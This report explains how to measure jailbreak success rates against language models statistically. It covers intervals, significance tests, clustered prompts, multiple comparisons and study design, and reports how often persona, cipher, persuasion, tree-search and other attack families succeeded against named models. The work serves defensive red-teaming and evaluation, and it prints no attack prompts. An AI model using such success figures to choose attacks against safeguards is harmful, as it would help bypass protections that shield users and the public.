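None of the 64 old jailbreaks that Failure First sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the true success rate for that mix of attacks at 5.6%. The limit for any single type of attack is much higher because each type had fewer trials. Zero successes in 17 persona prompts are consistent with a true rate of up to 20%, and zero in the smallest group, which has seven prompts, with a rate of up to 41%. A developer could not use this result to claim that Claude resists each of the six types of attack at least 95% of the time.

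For ciphers, the evidence about the model itself is weaker still, because only two of the 12 prompts got past Anthropic's filters. Both failed, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to 84%. The ten blocked prompts are good evidence about the filters, at least for ciphers like these.

These limits also hold only if the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts of interest. Failure First chose its 64 scenarios to represent particular techniques. The 5.6% limit therefore applies to a hypothetical population of similar prompts, and nobody can calculate a limit for techniques the collection leaves out.

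### Five attempts on each of two models

Testers can compare two models with Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of successes as given and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly. This probability is the *p*-value, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference.

Suppose an attack is tried five times on each model and works four times on the old model and never on the new one. There are 210 ways to place four successes among ten attempts. Five of these put all four successes on the old model and five put them all on the new one, so the two-sided *p*-value from Fisher's exact test is 10/210, or 0.048. If the attack works three times on the old model and never on the new one, the *p*-value is 20/120, or 0.17. With five attempts per model, the *p*-value falls below 0.05 only if the two counts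 differ by at least four.

A test this small will miss most real improvements. If a developer cut an attack's true success rate from 60% to 10%, five attempts on each model would give a significant result only about 22% of the time.

Failure First's pilot study had cells of this size. It ran five scenarios from each of five periods on two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models come from different developers, so the pilot does not compare generations, but the same arithmetic would apply if it did.

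| Type of attack | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Fisher's *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas (2022–23) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.17 |
| Ciphers (2023) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Many examples (2024) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Skeleton Key (2024) | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning (2025) | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Total | 4 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 0.20 |

No row has a p-value close to 0.05, and neither does the total. Failure First warns that five attempts per cell are too few for firm conclusions and that it did no significance testing. It still describes persona attacks as "fully mitigated" on Llama 3.2, although zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%. It also suggests that older attacks work less well than newer ones. Across the two models combined, persona attacks succeeded 3 times in 10 and reasoning attacks 5 times in 10, but chance alone would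 produce a difference at least this large more often than not (*p* = 0.65).

The project planned to expand the most interesting cells to at least 20 attempts. That would help a good deal, as this table shows for the case where the new model has no successes at all:

| Attempts per model | Upper limit for the new model | Successes needed on the old model for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 4 (80%) |
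| 20 | 17% | 5 (25%) |
| 64 | 5.6% | 6 (9.4%) |
| 300 | 1.2% | 6 (2.0%) |

Detecting smaller gains takes far more data. Testers would need more than 400 independent requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%. In Miller's example, which uses general test scores, detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions, even though both models answer the same ones.

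### Mistakes that an interval leaves out

Failure First's withdrawn result for Llama 3.3 was six successes in seven attempts, or 85.7%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 42% to 99.6%. Even a reader who allowed for that imprecision could have concluded that the attack worked at least four times in ten, but the corrected rate was about 8%.

The error came from the keyword classifier. Bad luck is not a believable explanation, because with a true rate of 8%, six or more successes in seven attempts would occur about once in 600,000 tests. An interval only describes how the count would vary if testers repeated the test with the same classifier. The corrected figure is also imprecise. If it represents 2 successes in 25 attempts, its interval runs from 1% to 26%.

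The pilot is an even better example, because Failure First published both sets of verdicts on the same 50 replies. The keyword classifier counted 8 successes in 25 on Llama 3.2 and 20 in 25 on DeepSeek-R1 (*p* ≈ 0.001). After the corrections, the counts were 4 and 9 (*p* = 0.20). A reader who trusted the first significance test would have been confident in a difference that came largely from the classifier. Claude reviewed Llama's replies and Gemini reviewed DeepSeek's, so part of the remaining gap could be a difference between the reviewers.

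### What counts as one trial?

So far, each attempt has counted as independent evidence. In jailbreak tests, attempts often aren't independent, because testers send the same prompt many times or disguise one harmful request in several ways.

Angell and colleagues drew ten replies to each jailbreak prompt, and a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. For most prompts, all ten scores were the same, so the last nine replies added almost no information. But for about a quarter of the prompts, the scores spanned at least 0.75, and for nearly one in five, they ranged from 0 to 1. A tester who drew only one reply to a prompt in this last group could have recorded a complete failure or a complete success. Some of the variation may come from the judge.

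Repeating a prompt is therefore worthwhile, but it cannot replace new prompts. In an example of Miller's, where the difficulty of questions is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second reply to each question cuts the variance of the overall score by a third. More replies can cut it by at most two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

The correct approach is to average the replies to each prompt and treat the prompts as the trials. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, instead ran 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and calculated its intervals as if it had 5,000 independent trials. If the five runs of a prompt always agreed, the intervals should have been √5, or about 2.2, times as wide. They would still have been narrow with 1,000 prompts, but the same shortcut can greatly understate the uncertainty in a small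 test. If ten prompts get ten replies each and none is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is 3.6% when counted as 100 trials and 31% when counted as ten. The 31% figure is right if a prompt that produces a harmful reply once always does.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians describe it with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

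*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of trials in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how alike those trials are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* is 0.7 in the example above, the design effect is 7.3, and 100 replies give as much information as about 14 independent ones.

Variants of one request also form clusters. Franco's 46,956 static attempts on Opus 4.8, for example, used only 7,826 different requests. If a request is harmless enough for the model to answer in one disguise, the model may well answer it in the others. Miller reports that accounting for similar clusters made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that translates the same questions into several languages, and about three times as large on a test with many questions about each passage of text.

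Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how misleading scores can be when many test problems come from few templates. The study used school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers, much as a stock jailbreak can carry different harmful requests. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were the same width in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

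Clustering can be much weaker than this. *ρ* was about 0.74 in the mathematics problems, but Qiu found a typical value of only 0.03 to 0.04 among programming tasks from the same software project. Neither figure necessarily applies to jailbreaks, so *ρ* has to be measured there. It could easily differ between a family of fixed templates and one that writes a new prompt for every request.

A common remedy is to resample whole clusters instead of single trials. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memory of AI agents, does this because its test cases come from shared families. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models play games, resampling clusters made the intervals for single models a median of 4.1 times wider.

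Resampling fails when a test has few clusters, because it can only draw from those clusters. In Qiu's experiments, its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one. Qiu corrects for this by estimating *ρ* from earlier results and widening the new intervals accordingly. For single-attempt scores on the concentrated tests, the corrected intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which is close to what a persistent attacker cares about, and the rate fell as low as 76%. A developer could apply the same correction using results from its previous model, though *ρ* may change between generations.

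If every trial uses the same scenario, no statistical correction can show how a model behaves in others. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when chatbots step in to protect someone, collected 30 replies per cell to a single story, and it states that its intervals do not support conclusions about other scenarios. A test that repeats one role-play prompt 30 times has the same limit, so a zero applies only to that prompt.

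### Three runs of a search

Automated searches need even more care, because each attack builds on earlier ones. Mitra's three searches per Gemma model each produced an archive of up to 288 attacks. These archives are better treated as three trials per model, because a search that finds a good trick early will reuse it in many cells. Treating every attack as independent would overstate the evidence, giving a *p*-value below one in a billion for the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

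Attack success rates against Gemma 2 varied widely between runs. For cybercrime, 11.1% of the final attacks worked in one run, 80.6% in another and 50.0% in the third. The overall rates for Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, while those for Gemma 3 stayed between 32.9% and 35.2%.

A permutation test calculates how often a random division of the six runs into two groups of three would separate them at least as well as the real one. There are 20 possible divisions. Even if every run against one model beats every run against the other, the real division and the same division with the groups swapped are 2 of the 20, so a two-sided *p*-value can never fall below 0.10. The first version of Mitra's paper reported impossible values of 0.030 and 0.032 because a programming error left out some reorderings of the observed result. The revised version withdraws them and makes no claims of significance.

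Mitra recommends at least five runs per model. Four could be enough in principle, since complete separation would give a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, but a single overlapping run could make the result non-significant.

The evidence still has some value, even though the permutation test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.10. The test gives that value both for Gemma 2 against Gemma 3 and for Gemma 3 against Gemma 4, because the runs don't overlap in either pair, but the second difference is much more convincing. A t-test, which also uses the size of the gap and the spread of the runs, gives about 0.14 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second. However, it assumes that the runs follow a bell curve, and three runs are far too few to check that.

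Mitra's test of the 400 HarmBench requests without any search gives better statistical support for a decline in safety from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. It drew about 21 harmful replies from Gemma 2 and 45 from Gemma 3 (Fisher's test, *p* ≈ 0.003). The test covers only plain requests, and results for similar requests may be correlated, but it does not depend on chance variation in three searches.

### Many cells at once

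When nothing has changed, a test with a 5% threshold still gives a false alarm in up to one comparison in 20. Across 30 such comparisons, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Somebody who picks the most alarming cell in a table of 30 and tests only that one has in effect made all 30 comparisons.

Franco's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 has 30 cells. Chance cannot explain the main results, such as the fall in successful persuasion attacks from 235 to 33, but it could explain the three cells in which Fable 5 did worse. If we treat the attempts as independent, the two larger rises, from 29 to 39 and from 80 to 94 successes, have *p*-values of roughly 0.3, and the third rise was only two successes. None would be significant even if it were the only cell in the study, so they are poor evidence that Fable 5 is weaker than Opus 4.8 anywhere.

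The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 30 cells, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0017. Some of Franco's results for Fable 5.1 easily meet it, such as the rise from 1 to 34 successful persuasion attacks on child safety. In the same category, the fall from 76 to 41 under tree search has a *p*-value of about 0.001. That comparison has 20 cells, so its threshold is 0.0025, and the result meets it. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but the change of scorer could still plausibly explain it.

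With five attempts per model, no result can remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons once there are seven or more cells, because even the most extreme result, five successes against none, has a *p*-value of 0.008. Mitra's 288 cells hold at most three attacks per model, one from each run, so no single cell could reach 0.05, even before correction.

Testers who cannot run more attempts in every cell have two reasonable options. They can use the table only to pick out suspicious cells, then run new prompts in those cells and ignore the old results. Or they can analyse all the cells together. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) does this for individual test questions, treating their success rates as draws from a shared distribution. Applied to cells, this method would pull extreme results from small samples towards the average, which would prevent many false alarms. But if the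 testers had tried one attack family only five times, it could also hide that the new model had really become weaker against that family.

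## How can a study show that gains differ between attack types?

A study has to compare the gains with each other, because testing each gain separately can't settle the question. Suppose a new model does significantly better than the old one against role-play, while its improvement against ciphers is not significant. It is tempting to conclude that the gain did not carry over. In this invented example, with 1,000 attempts in every cell, that would be a mistake:

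| Attack family | Successes, old model | Successes, new model | Gain | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 100 | 70 | 3 points | 0.02 |
| Ciphers | 100 | 80 | 2 points | 0.12 |

The gains differ by only one point. If they were really equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time (*p* = 0.58).

Medical researchers make the same mistake when they compare groups such as older and younger patients. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, calls it incorrect to infer a difference between two groups from one significant result and one non-significant result. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, gives a more extreme example. Most researchers treat *p* = 0.005 as very strong evidence and ignore *p* = 0.2, but two such results are only about 1.5 standard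 errors apart. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The difference between two estimates has a larger standard error than either estimate alone, so this difference is only about 1.1 times its own standard error, and significance requires 1.96.

On decision and cognitive harms, successful persuasion attacks fell significantly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 (40 to 10), while successful tree searches rose, but not significantly (80 to 94). A direct test of the difference between these changes gives *p* ≈ 0.003, treating the attempts as independent. Because this was one of ten types of harm, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, which the result narrowly meets. This is fair evidence that the gain against persuasion did not carry over to tree search on these requests.

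### The difference between two gains

The quantity to test is the gain against family *f* minus the gain against family *g*:

*D = G(f) − G(g) = [p(old,f) − p(new,f)] − [p(old,g) − p(new,g)]*

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of changing the model depends on the attack. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses the same expression for trials of two treatments, where the four cells are patients who receive one treatment, the other, both or neither.

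The standard error of *D* is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four cells. Dividing *D* by this standard error gives *z*, and a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

*D* is less precise than a single gain because it combines the chance errors of four cells instead of two. If each cell's rate has a variance (squared standard error) of *v*, a single gain has a variance of 2*v*, the difference between two gains has 4*v*, and their average has only *v*. A study can therefore measure the average improvement quite precisely but still provide little evidence about whether the improvement was the same for both attack types.

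How much more data the difference needs depends on its size. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), another post on Gelman's blog, works through three cases, which here become gains in percentage points against two attack families:

| Gains against the two families | Average gain | Difference | Data needed to detect the difference, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
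| 25 and 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as much |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as much |
| 40 and 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |

It is fairly easy to detect that a gain does not carry over at all, but much harder to detect that it carries over only in part. In the first row, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average gain has only about a 10% chance of detecting the difference in gains between attack types. If it does find a significant difference, its estimate will be more than three times too large on average, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance in a study this small.

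### Percentage points or proportions?

The answer can also depend on how testers measure the gains. These are the changes for the three Claude models, calculated from Franco's counts, with 7,826 attempts in every cell and all attempts treated as independent:

| Change of model | Tree search | Persuasion | *z* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, in points | fell 3.5 | fell 2.6 | 2.0 |
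| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, as a proportion | fell 41% | fell 86% | 7.3 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, in points | rose 3.7 | rose 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, as a multiple | 1.7 times | 18 times | 12.4 |

Fable 5's gain was larger against tree search when measured in points, but larger against persuasion when measured as a proportion. Saying that it improved more against one of them is therefore meaningless without specifying the scale.

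The evidence is also much stronger for a proportional difference than for a difference in points. The difference in points is 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.8, and it would no longer be significant if related requests made the variance 9% larger than this calculation assumes. The proportional difference would remain significant even if the variance were ten times as large.

Percentage points are a useful measure for a company that wants to know how many harmful replies the new model prevents. If attackers try 1,000 requests once each, Fable 5 gives about 35 fewer harmful replies than Opus 4.8 under tree search and 26 fewer under persuasion.

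Proportions are useful for someone who wants to know how much harder attackers have to work. An attacker who tried one request after another would need about 12 tree searches on average to get a harmful reply from Opus 4.8 and 20 from Fable 5. With persuasion, the attacker would need about 33 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 237 on Fable 5.

Proportional reductions are also usually better than percentage-point reductions for judging carry-over. A safeguard that stops half of all harmful replies, whatever the attack, would cut one attack family's success rate from 20% to 10% and another's from 2% to 1%. The gains are 10 points and 1 point, although the safeguard worked equally well against both.

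The static disguises are a real example. Fable 5's gain against them was far smaller in points than its gain against persuasion (*z* ≈ 12), but chance could easily explain the difference between the proportional falls of 79% and 86% (*z* ≈ 1.3). The comparison in points alone would look like a clear failure to carry over.

However, a relative reduction can make a tiny change sound important. A fall from 0.2% to 0.1% halves the success rate but prevents only one harmful reply in 1,000 attempts. The CONSORT guideline recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes, partly because doctors and patients tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure.

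Testers should choose the main scale for comparing gains before they see the results. If two attack families start from different success rates and the new model changes those rates, the gains cannot be equal in both percentage points and proportions. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states the general rule that when two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these scales. Testers who can choose the scale afterwards therefore have two chances to report that the gains differ. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, recommends defining the comparison, its scale and the population it applies to before any statistical analysis.

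The rises from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 differ clearly on both scales, but the change of attacker affects this test too. The two rises would be equal in points only if the new attacker persuaded Fable 5 about 3.9% of the time, roughly nine times as often as the old one did, and was no better at tree search. That seems unlikely, though a smaller advantage could explain part of the difference.

### How much data is enough?

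The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For a comparison of two success rates, this approximate formula gives the number of independent requests per model needed for 80% power:

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The constant comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 80% power. For a difference between gains, testers instead add up *p*(1 − *p*) for all four cells and divide by the square of *D*.

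| What the study should be able to do | Requests per model, for each family |
|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| Detect a fall from 5% to 2.5% | about 900 |
| Tell a fall from 20% to 10% in one family from no change at 20% in another | about 450 |
| Tell a fall from 20% to 10% in one family from a fall from 20% to 15% in another | about 1,700 |
| Rule out a worsening of 2 points when the old rate is 5% | about 1,900 |

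Halving a success rate is harder to detect when the rate is already low, so safer models need larger tests. Even Franco's study was rather small for comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 in percentage points. If the true difference between the two gains is 0.9 points, a study of that size would detect it only about half the time. Reaching 80% power would require about 14,700 requests in each cell. Most of the chance error came from tree search, so doubling the tree-search attempts would have reduced the variance by about 40%, while doubling the persuasion attempts would have reduced it by about 10%.

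The last row of the table is for a non-inferiority test, which a developer can use to show that a new model is no worse against some attack family. Finding no significant worsening isn't enough, because a tiny study would rarely find one even if it existed. The testers first choose a margin, which is the largest worsening they will accept. The new model passes only if the whole 95% interval for the worsening lies below that margin. The figure of 1,900 assumes that the two models are equally safe.

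With an allowed margin of 2 points, Fable 5.1 would pass such a test against Opus 4.8 for tree search. The attack success rate was 0.2 points higher against Fable 5.1, with an interval from 0.6 points better to 1.1 points worse. Fable 5.1 would fail for persuasion, where it was 4.6 points worse. Both results are harder to interpret because the attacker also changed.

A margin of 2 points is more lenient when the old success rate is low. At an old rate of 5%, it allows up to 40% more successful attacks, which some developers might accept. Persuasion attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.42% of the time, and the same margin would let that rate rise almost sixfold. A margin of 1 point is safer, but it requires four times as many requests, or about 7,500 per model at a 5% rate.

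Small losses can also add up. If each of four releases were 1.5 points worse than the one before, every release could pass a test that allows a 2-point loss, yet the last model would be 6 points worse than the original. Testers can prevent this by comparing each new model with the best earlier model as well as with its immediate predecessor.

### Sending both models the same requests

If testers send the same requests to both generations, they can compare the results request by request, so that differences in how hard the requests are add less noise. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no results. It ignores the requests on which both models did the same thing and compares the two kinds of disagreement:

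*z = (b − c) / √(b + c)*

Here *b* is the number of requests that succeeded only on the old model, and *c* is the number that succeeded only on the new one.

In the invented example at the start of this section, ciphers succeeded 100 times on the old model and 80 times on the new one. If 65 of the same requests succeeded on both, then *b* is 35, *c* is 15 and *z* is 2.8, so the *p*-value is about 0.005 instead of 0.12. If the two sets of successes had been unrelated, only about eight requests would have succeeded on both, and pairing would not have helped. Miller recommends publishing the correlation between the models' scores along with the difference and its standard error, so that readers can see how much pairing helped.

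With adaptive attacks, the two models never receive the same prompts, but testers can still pair the results by the original harmful request. To compare two families, they can calculate *D* for each request and average the results. Someone with Franco's data could run this analysis, but it might not add much precision because the three models had largely different weak spots.

### Mixed models and thin cells

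A mixed model is a regression that can handle many generations, attack families and repeated requests at once. A simple version looks like this:

*log-odds of success = baseline + model + family + (model × family) + request*

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The *model × family* term is the interaction, and the *request* term allows some requests to be easier than others. When success rates are low, an interaction in log-odds is very close to a comparison of proportional changes, so choosing this regression also means choosing a scale. To get an answer in percentage points, testers have to convert the estimates back into success rates.

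*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that this approach gives the same results as Miller's paired and clustered formulas for two models, and extends it to any number of models. In a test of six open models on 1,497 shared questions, claims that one model was better than another were reliable only when the analysis accounted for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

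*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a paper for NIST, the US government's standards agency, applies statistical mixed models to results from 22 language models. It distinguishes a language model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on all similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that two language models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. For jailbreaks, the fixed-set score may be enough to show that particular old prompts have started working again, but a claim about a whole attack family needs the expected score, which has wider uncertainty intervals. Mixed models narrowed those intervals in NIST's tests, but they rely on more assumptions.

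Mixed models can also use partial pooling, in which cells with little data borrow information from the others. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a framework called HiBayES for this kind of analysis, because test results usually come in layers, such as repeated tries within questions and questions within subjects. In a simple form of partial pooling, the estimate for one family is a weighted average:

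*estimated gain = w × (the family's own gain) + (1 − w) × (average gain over all families)*

*w = τ² / (τ² + s²)*

Here *s* is the standard error of the family's own gain, and *τ* measures how much the true gains vary between families. A small cell has a large *s*, so it gets a small weight.

Suppose the average gain is 10 points and *τ* is 5 points. In one family, four of 20 attempts succeed against the old model and six of 20 against the new one, so the new model looks 10 points worse. The standard error is about 13.6 points, *w* is about 0.12 and the pooled estimate is a gain of 7.6 points. With the same success rates and 1,000 attempts per model, *w* would be about 0.87 and the estimate would be a loss of 7.4 points.

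The estimate of 7.6 points is reasonable only if, before the test, the testers had no reason to expect this family to differ from the others. That assumption may be acceptable for several well-known attacks, but not for a family the developer has never seen, because the average comes from attacks the developer may have trained against. Pooling familiar and unfamiliar families would assume much of the carry-over the study is supposed to test. Testers should calculate a separate average for unfamiliar families and publish the raw counts beside every pooled estimate. They also need more than a few families to estimate *τ*.

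### A study that could answer the question

A good study would test both generations in the same weeks, at their default settings. It would use the same attacking model, the same judge and the same limit on messages. A delay is risky because the developer may change its filters or withdraw the old model. The following design uses 2,000 harmful requests written for the study and allows each fresh attack up to 30 messages per request. It has three parts:

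| Part | Attacks | Messages to the two models, at most | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old corpus | 2,000 stored prompts, three tries each | 12,000 | Whether copied jailbreaks still work, and whether old weaknesses have returned |
| Fresh attacks | Two known adaptive families, run separately against each model | 240,000 | Whether the new model better resists attackers who write new prompts with known methods |
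| Withheld attacks | Three families that neither developer nor public has seen | 360,000 | Whether the gain extends to these unfamiliar methods |

Testing the old corpus takes little effort, and it should include prompts that failed on the old model so that the test can detect a decline in safety.

The fresh attacks cost much more. In Franco's study, iterative refinement could use about 750,000 messages on a single model, and the campaign against Fable 5.1 stopped when the credits ran out. This whole design needs at most 612,000 messages to the two models, and running the attacker and the judge costs extra. Testers should work through the cells in random order so that, if the money runs out, every cell is somewhat smaller but no family is missing.

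People also have to check the judge. If they label 200 replies from each of the two models for each of the six sets of attacks, they will label 2,400 replies, which takes about 80 hours at two minutes each.

Before the first attack, the testers should publish the list of cells, the definition of success, the main test and the sample-size calculation. The CONSORT guideline includes similar details in its recommendations for medical trials, such as the rates the researchers expect and the difference they want to detect. It also warns that later studies are especially unlikely to confirm subgroup differences that researchers looked for only after seeing the data.

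The main test would compare the average proportional fall in success rates for the two known attack families with the average for the three withheld ones. Suppose attacks from every family succeed 10% of the time on the old model. If that rate falls by half on the new model for the known families but only by a third for the withheld ones, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the results are independent. If results for similar requests tend to agree, the study will need more requests to have the same chance.

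The testers would also check separately that the new model is no more than 2 percentage points worse against any single family. If attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the old model, 2,000 requests would be just enough for this check. If they succeeded 10% of the time, the testers would need about 3,500 requests or a wider margin.

All other comparisons should be secondary, with a correction that covers them all, including those that turn out to be uninteresting. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this with Holm's method. With ten comparisons, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9 and so on, until one fails. Holm's method detects more real differences than the Bonferroni correction, with the same protection against false alarms.

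Three withheld attack families are enough to show that a gain did not extend to some new attacks, but too few to show that gains usually do extend to new attacks. For the broader claim, the number of families matters more than the number of attempts. If new families were as likely to show a loss as a gain, all three would show a gain one time in eight, and all of five would do so one time in 32.

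The withheld attack families are also the hardest part to maintain. Skilled people have to invent methods that differ from published ones and keep them secret until the test. Testing a hosted model sends the prompts to its developer, so each family can be used as a withheld one only once. Testers will need new families for the next generation and will have to retest the current model with them for comparison.
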